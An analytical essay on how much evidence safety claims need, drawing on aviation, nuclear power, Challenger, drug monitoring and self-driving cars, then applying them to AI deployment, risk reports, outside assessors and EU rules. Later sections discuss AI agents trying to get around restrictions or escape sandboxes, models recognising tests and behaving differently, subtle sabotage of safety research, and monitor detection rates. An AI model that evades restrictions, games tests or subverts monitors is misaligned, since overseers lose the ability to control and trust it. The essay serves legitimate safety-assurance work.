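American airlines once needed special permission to fly a twin-engine aircraft more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The FAA relaxed this limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes over the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (FAA, 2007) describes the evidence the agency required.

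The FAA normally evaluated a combination of aircraft and engine only after it had at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. To qualify for 120 minutes, its engines could shut down in flight no more than about 0.05 times per 1,000 hours. For 180 minutes, the limit was 0.02. If a combination met only the looser limit, the applicant could apply for 180 minutes after a year at 120, but had to show that fixing the causes of past shutdowns would bring the rate down to 0.02.

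The stepwise view of AI deployment is similar, except that the FAA relied on a record that included failures. An engine that only just qualified for 120 minutes would have shut down about 12 times in 250,000 hours, and one that only just qualified for 180 minutes about five times. The FAA could therefore measure how often one engine shuts down, which the aircraft can survive, and use that rate to judge the risk of losing both.

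On an eight-hour flight with two engines that each stop 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one stops is about 1 in 3,100. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both engines will stop in this way on roughly one flight in 50 million.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In 1983 mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left the same oil seals off each one. All three engines lost oil, and the crew landed safely only because they restarted one of them. FAA rules now restrict when the same mechanic can work on the same system on both engines of a twin-engine plane during one maintenance visit.

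By 2004 airlines were making more than 1,000 of these extended flights a day, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and engines were shutting down less than half as often. The FAA still monitors shutdowns across the world fleet and can withdraw its approval. Starting with the Boeing 777, it also accepted applications without the usual service experience. By then engineers knew a great deal about why engines stop, so a manufacturer could show through design and testing that it had dealt with those causes.

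### Nuclear power: several layers and a long list of accidents

Britain's nuclear regulator, according to Bishop and colleagues, asks for a safety argument with two "legs" for a computer system. One is the quality of the work that produced the system, and the other is a set of independent checks that includes statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this more realistic than the approach in aviation.

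Such testing is feasible because each system has a fairly modest target. Suppose a system that shuts down a reactor must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure, according to a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from an international standard, and engineers can simulate that many. If a second, different system meets the same target and fails independently of the first, both will fail no more than once in 100 million demands, a rate too low for anyone to have tested directly.

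Nuclear engineers call this use of successive barriers defence in depth. In the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, several barriers failed at once. The plant's designers had planned for a tsunami of about three metres, the height of the wave that reached a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile, and the operator later raised the figure to nearly six. The plant ran for 40 years without a wave that tested either figure. The 2011 wave was about 14 metres high and flooded backup generators, switchgear and batteries that the reactors needed for cooling.

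Forty years without a huge tsunami were very weak evidence that the coast was safe. If a wave that size comes once in 1,000 years, there is a 96% chance of not seeing one in 40. Geologists had found better evidence in deposits that a huge tsunami left on the same coast in 869.

Engineers also estimate the risk of an accident by listing sequences of failures that could lead to one and adding up their probabilities. The first large study of this kind, published by the US government in 1975, put the chance of a melted core at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima, so at that rate we would expect fewer than one melted core. At least five had melted, in three accidents. The comparison is loose, since the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl's was very different. But any such total leaves out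 the sequences nobody has listed, and nobody can calculate how much risk those add.

Regulators reduce this problem by studying near misses. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and they realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned that the same error at higher power could be disastrous, but the warning did not reach the operators of similar plants. In 1979 operators at Three Mile Island made the same error after a valve of the same kind stuck open, and about half the core melted.

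The US regulator then started a programme that estimates how close each reported event came to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of damage to at least one in a million. This lets the regulator learn from a year in which no reactor had an accident.

### Challenger and the damage that flights survived

A near miss can also make people more confident than they should be. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. On the second flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them. More O-rings were damaged on later flights, but the first 24 missions all returned safely. On the 25th, in January 1986, an O-ring failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

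In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. When they first saw the damage, they treated it as a departure from the design, investigated it, and found reasons to think the joint would hold. Later flights seemed to prove them right, so they came to see that amount of damage as normal and judged the next, slightly worse case against it. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed the rules, which is more worrying than if managers had been reckless, because following the same rules more strictly would not have helped.

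The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, attacked the reasoning in an appendix to its report. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. The flight record gave little basis for choosing between these estimates, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Over the programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

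Feynman also objected to NASA's argument that the O-rings had a safety factor of three because they had eroded only a third of the way through. He compared them to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. That bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

The undamaged flights were useful evidence, but only when compared with the damaged ones. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would make the O-rings dangerous. The discussion focused on flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so temperature did not seem decisive. The commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage. All four launches with joints colder than 18°C had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about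 20 warmer launches. The coldest joint temperature on those flights was 12°C, and the air was about 2°C on the morning of Challenger's launch. NASA was relying on a record from warmer weather, and even that record showed that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

### Medicine: approving a drug before its rare harms are known

Drug regulators accept that they will approve some medicines before anyone knows their rarest harms. If a drug seriously injures 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no such injury. By the rule of three, the trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including one. For long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, the international guideline recommends data on about 1,500 people, of whom only 100 need to have taken the drug for a year. If none of those 100 suffers a particular harm,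 regulators can rule out only a rate above about 3% a year, with 95% confidence.

Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Many of these systems date from the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and promoted it as exceptionally safe, partly because tests on rodents had not found a lethal dose. The company had not tested whether the drug harmed unborn animals. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The safety record was accurate about what the tests measured, which was whether the drug poisoned the animal that took it.

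Doctors eventually noticed thalidomide's effects because the malformations were so unusual. A drug's harm is much harder to notice when it makes a common illness more common. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib, as Vioxx, from 1999 to 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the people taking it might have had one anyway, so doctors had little reason to suspect the drug when a patient did. In a trial of about 8,000 people, those on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people showed that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with a placebo.

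Reports from doctors also miss most side effects. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. If doctors report only 6% of side effects, a million patients without a single report would rule out only rates above about 1 in 20,000, compared with 3 in a million if doctors reported everything.

### Road vehicles: how many miles are enough

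In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, divided 3 by that rate to get the 275 million miles without a death mentioned earlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Prior confidence in the design can greatly shorten the testing required, or lengthen it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the same question. Before any road testing, an assessor states how confident she is that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. She then wants to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

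| What the assessor believes beforehand | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Nothing stated (Kalra and Paddock's method) | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | 69 million |
| 10% confident of this | 476 million |
| The old version has passed with 69 million miles, and she is 99% confident that the new one is no worse | 19 million more |
| The same, but only 80% confident that the new one is no worse | 170 million more |

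In the last row, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, even though it is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong reasons to trust the first version's design, but is only 80% confident that the second is no worse. The old car's record cannot remove the remaining 20% doubt, which only driving the new version can reduce.

It is also hard to justify 90% confidence in a car that depends on machine learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simpler safety system that stops the car and that engineers could verify by ordinary methods. Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful, because some dangers are difficult to detect and a monitor's effectiveness depends on the mistakes of the particular car it monitors, so engineers cannot establish it separately from the car.

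Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper. By September 2025 it had reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers would cause an average of 1.4 deaths over that distance, and would have a 25% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would not have met Kalra and Paddock's standard. But crashes that cause serious injuries are far more common than fatal ones, and common enough to measure over that distance. Waymo reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, which is good evidence about its safety on the streets where it operates.

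Developers cannot tell from a car's mileage which dangerous situations it has yet to meet. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a sensor cannot cope with low sun. It classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must make the known hazardous situations acceptably safe, and search for unknown ones through varied tests, simulation and driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

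In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise encountered one of these unknown situations in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but it misidentified the type of collision and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, and Cruise had not learned from millions of driverless miles that it could be so dangerous.

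Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers must keep updating the safety case from experience on the road. Bishop and colleagues distinguish "lagging" indicators, such as accidents, from "leading" ones, such as near misses or moments when a human driver has to take over. Leading indicators provide data sooner, but somebody has to show that they predict accidents. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing a safety claim on a falling trend in human takeovers.

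### What AI developers can borrow

Safety claims with stated limits are the easiest to apply to AI. The FAA approved a particular aircraft with a particular engine for a stated number of minutes. An AI developer could approve one version of a model, with a fixed set of tools, to work unattended for one hour, and later for four. To justify the longer period as the FAA did, the developer would need to count a minor failure that is common enough to measure and can lead to the major one in a known way. It might count an agent's attempts to get around a restriction. If 1 session in 10,000 includes an attempt, and 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past the barrier, then 1 session in 10 million ends in an escape. The developer could measure the first two rates with far fewer sessions than the third.

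The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption that the barrier's failure rate stays the same. A more persistent agent may both make more attempts to get past the barrier and be better at it, whereas one engine's failure is not a deliberate attempt to stop the other. The same concern applies to defence in depth. Unlike the water at Fukushima, an agent can look for weak points and try another barrier when one stops it. Separate layers are still useful because the agent has to get past all of them, and each attempt gives monitors another chance to notice. But developers should not multiply the layers' failure rates together as if they were independent.

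AI developers can apply safety margins in the form of containment. Limits on what an agent can reach, like the steel box around the 787's battery, reduce the damage even if nobody predicted the cause. The usual engineering margin is harder to define for AI because it requires a known stress factor, such as the load on a bridge or the distance to an airport. The relevant stress might be the length of the task, the number of tools or the model's own ability, but nobody has shown which of these predicts dangerous behaviour well enough to set a limit. Feynman's objection also applies. If developers expected an agent never to attack its sandbox and it does, the design has failed even if the last barrier stops it.

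Incident reporting is probably the most useful practice to copy. Airlines must report serious incidents as well as accidents, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades this system has operated. Disclosure has already helped AI companies, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to discover similar breaches by its own models. But OpenAI also repeated the mistake made after Davis-Besse by failing to convey the significance of its May warning to the staff who needed it. As in medicine, developers should also measure how many harms go unreported. For harms that are common even without AI, such as worsening mental health, they should compare people who use the system with similar people who don't.

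### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these methods assume that a design stays the same long enough to build up a record. An operator could fly an aircraft for a year under a 120-minute limit before asking for 180, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by then. The last two rows of the table show how large a setback that can be, since few developers could justify 99% confidence that a more capable successor is no worse.

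The other industries also mostly test things that do not respond to being tested. O-rings erode the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The best-known exception is Volkswagen, which programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Years of good laboratory results were no evidence of what the cars emitted on the road, and more of the same tests would not have helped.

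Researchers caught the cheating by testing the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, and European regulators later made road tests compulsory. AI developers can likewise make their tests more realistic. But investigators could also search Volkswagen's software for the code that recognised the test, and that software could not learn on its own to recognise a new test. Developers cannot yet search a language model's weights so reliably, and each new model may be better than the last at telling a realistic test from real use.

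## What standard of proof a safety claim should meet

Two people can agree about what a clean record shows and still disagree about whether it is enough evidence to release the model, because they disagree about how bad an accident would be. Suppose both put the chance of a serious accident in the first year at 1 in 1,000. One thinks the harm would be a hundred times the benefit of a year's use, and wants to release the model. The other thinks it would be a million times that benefit, and wants to wait.

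### Inductive risk

In philosophy, inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that it forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

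Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This division of labour is attractive for AI too, with testers supplying the probability and a company or regulator making the decision.

Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements enter when researchers classify their data, before they decide whether it supports a claim. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling a doubtful slide a tumour risks exaggerating the danger, while not doing so risks understating it. AI testers face the same choice when they label a borderline transcript. Counting only unmistakable deception will give them a cleaner record than including doubtful cases, so they should report how many doubtful cases there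 were.

### A simple decision rule

Let B be the benefit of releasing a system now, L the loss if it causes the harm, and p the probability that it does. On average, release gains B − pL compared with not releasing, so it is worthwhile only if p is below B/L.

B covers only what people would lose by waiting. If a safer version will be ready in three months, B is the value of three months' use.

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent sessions, each worth $1, and a perfect monitor finds no instance of the harm. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm occurs in at most about 1 session in 1,000 under the same conditions.

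Suppose first that the harm is a deleted file that costs $200 to restore. The developer can tolerate this in up to 1 in 200 sessions, and the ceiling is only 1 in 1,000. Even at the ceiling, the average loss is 20 cents a session, so the record justifies release for this harm.

If the harm is instead a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 10 billion, and the ceiling is ten million times too high. The developer would need about 30 billion clean sessions to bring the ceiling down to that rate. It may have excellent reasons to think that such attacks are much rarer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, but those reasons can't come from these 3,000 sessions.

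The rule treats a catastrophe as an ordinary loss, only larger, although many people would want extra caution about a loss that nobody can reverse. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. A company that counts all of its own revenue, but counts strangers' losses only to the extent that it might have to pay for them, will accept too much risk.

### From the threshold to the amount of testing

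Kaur uses similar reasoning to work out how much a clean test must show. The starting point is the loss ratio, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. A developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 divided by this ratio. The clean record therefore has to multiply the odds by no more than

1 / (loss ratio × prior odds).

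If a regulator thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the test record must cut those odds by a factor of 100. As in Kaur's earlier comparison, the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one. The regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure if the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts, 9,204 if it fails once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. Starting with odds of 1 to 4 that the model is unsafe lowers the first figure only to 639.

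Raising the loss ratio from 100 to a million only triples the number of prompts needed, from 915 to about 2,700, if both failure rates stay fixed. But the "acceptable" model then still fails once in 200 prompts, which nobody would accept if the failure were a catastrophe. As the loss grows, the tolerable failure rate shrinks and the number of prompts rises in proportion, which is why the cyberattack example needs billions of sessions.

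### Who has to prove what

A threshold doesn't determine what should happen when the evidence is too weak to show whether a system is above or below it, so someone has to bear the burden of proof in those cases.

One view is that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, goes further in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, arguing that governments should require safety guarantees before development starts. It argues that tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, and that somebody could steal a dangerous model its developer kept private. It points out that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite prior testing. Competition also tempts companies to release too early.

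The proposal is awkward because, if tests on a finished model miss so much, a developer will have even less evidence about a model it has not yet trained. The developer could commit to limits on what it will build and to ways of containing the model, but it could hardly guarantee how the model will behave.

Adam Thierer's 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* takes the opposite view, that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. On this view, delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. Nobody can prove that a system will never cause harm, and some evidence comes only from use, as OpenAI found when its long-running model got around restrictions in ways that no earlier test had revealed.

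Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. They make no policy recommendations, but they report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, without waiting for proof of harm or safety. This response was sensible if the safeguards worked, and it made the case for safety depend partly on evidence about the safeguards, not only on evidence about the models.

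Placing the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to pay for better tests. A test with a 5% chance of revealing a hazard will usually find nothing even if the hazard exists, and then nobody can show whether the system is safe or dangerous. If critics bear the burden, the developer can release the system without a better test. Developers are also better placed to produce evidence, because they control the models, the logs and most of the access.

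Allowing a release by default seems reasonable when the possible harms are mild and reversible, but much less so when they are irreversible. Developers do learn from how people use a system, but this supports a limited release with close monitoring, since they don't need a hundred million users to learn something.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6. Both times it found weaknesses in the evidence but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of the model's record in public use.

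Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for the tests to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they might have meant 1% or 49%. Five initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them, and one never answered the question directly.

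METR considered this evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

The other argument concerned sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but said METR would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. METR doubted how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that others found.

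The lack of incidents is much better evidence that a model cannot automate a field of science than that it does not subtly weaken safety research. If a model could automate a field, many users would be trying to get it to do so, and success would be hard to miss. But a model that subtly weakened safety research would probably also get through several weeks without a major public incident. In both cases the evidence arrived after release, so it could not have justified the release.

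Anthropic had avoided this problem in its first such report by leaving out most of the evidence from Claude Opus 4's public use, so that the argument could also apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks (Anthropic, 2025). The company judged that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. METR was similarly cautious about Opus 4.6, because it thought the changes since Opus 4.5 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one.

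By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer detected capability gains. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

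Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favourable rating. But the decision rule requires a numerical probability, and one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 100 while another takes it to mean 1 in 100,000. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the first reader should oppose release and the second should support it.

### OpenAI's reviews and the embedded assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and they are still far off. Under the system OpenAI described in November, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The absence of problems at one stage therefore becomes evidence at the next, and reviewers have to decide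 whether it still applies.

A company's own reviewers have a stake in the answer. Both companies have therefore invited outsiders to work inside them, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both also sought significant control over what the outsiders could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's spring review of the research argument, but it did not, and it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can no longer veto publication.

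OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), two of the four claims Apollo will examine are that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Examining the second claim will help Apollo judge how much the clean record described in the first is worth. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run.

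The assessors have less access than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to that. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

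Limits on publication also affect what the public can infer. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

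Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some hazard, and an assessor has an 80% chance of finding it if it exists. If the assessor could always publish, a report that mentions no hazard would lower the reader's estimate to about 5%. If confidentiality would keep half of such findings out of the report, the estimate would fall only to about 13%. The public report provides no evidence about an internal-only model that the assessor may not discuss.

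Two of the terms reduce this problem. Transluce and Apollo can say when restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore learn more from a clean report than the public can.

Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's own search. The AI agent that Anthropic used for its July review of cybersecurity tests missed some transcripts, including the one with the fourth breach. The company noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

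### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must send regulators a report on each model that poses "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. They must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, state the safety margin they have allowed, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

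The code lets a developer skip some steps, including the independent outside evaluation it would otherwise need, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no differences, such as in design, abilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

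This limit is sensible because it lets a developer reuse an earlier judgement for a smaller or slightly altered model, but not for a more capable successor. But it relies on benchmarks, and when both models get nearly full marks, equal scores don't show that they are equally capable. Anthropic has already reported that its most concrete tests can no longer measure improvements.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will apply the EU's rules by reconsidering the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

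### Wording the claim

Developers could make many of their claims valid without collecting more data. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI companies and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. A company that gets a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts can say that the failure rate on such prompts is probably below 1 in 174, assuming the prompts are independent. It should make that claim even when it suspects the true rate is far lower, because the test provides almost no evidence for a stronger one.

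Suppose a company has run an agent for 30,000 independent sessions and its monitor has flagged no attempt to get around a restriction. The monitor caught 90 of 100 such attempts that the company planted, so the company cautiously assumes that it catches only 80% of attempts. The 30,000 sessions then count as 24,000, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is 3 divided by 24,000, or 1 in 8,000 sessions.

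| | Overclaim | Sound claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | "Extensive testing" | 30,000 independent sessions with no flagged attempts |
| Conditions | None stated | Version 2 of the agent, used by our own staff for up to an hour, with no internet access |
| Detection sensitivity | "We observed no attempts" | The monitor caught 90 of 100 planted attempts, and we assume that it catches 80% of real ones |
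| Rate excluded | "The agent does not bypass restrictions" | More than 1 session in 8,000 with an attempt, at about 95% confidence |
| What would void the claim | Nothing | Retraining, new tools, longer sessions, outside users, a missed attempt coming to light, or evidence that the agent behaves differently when monitored |

Both columns describe the same record. The sound claim is less comforting but more useful. If staff run 100,000 sessions a day under the same conditions, the claim is consistent with up to 12 or 13 attempts a day. A reader can then weigh the harm each attempt might do against the value of the work.

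Developers tend not to specify what evidence would count against their safety claims. METR complained that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes a similar criticism of the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google DeepMind was working to improve, so the reviewers wanted it to specify what behaviour would make the case invalid. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

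A safety claim should specify which safeguards were running. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, but The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over the following eleven months. A claim about "Claude" would have appeared to cover those chats unless it specified that the filters were on.
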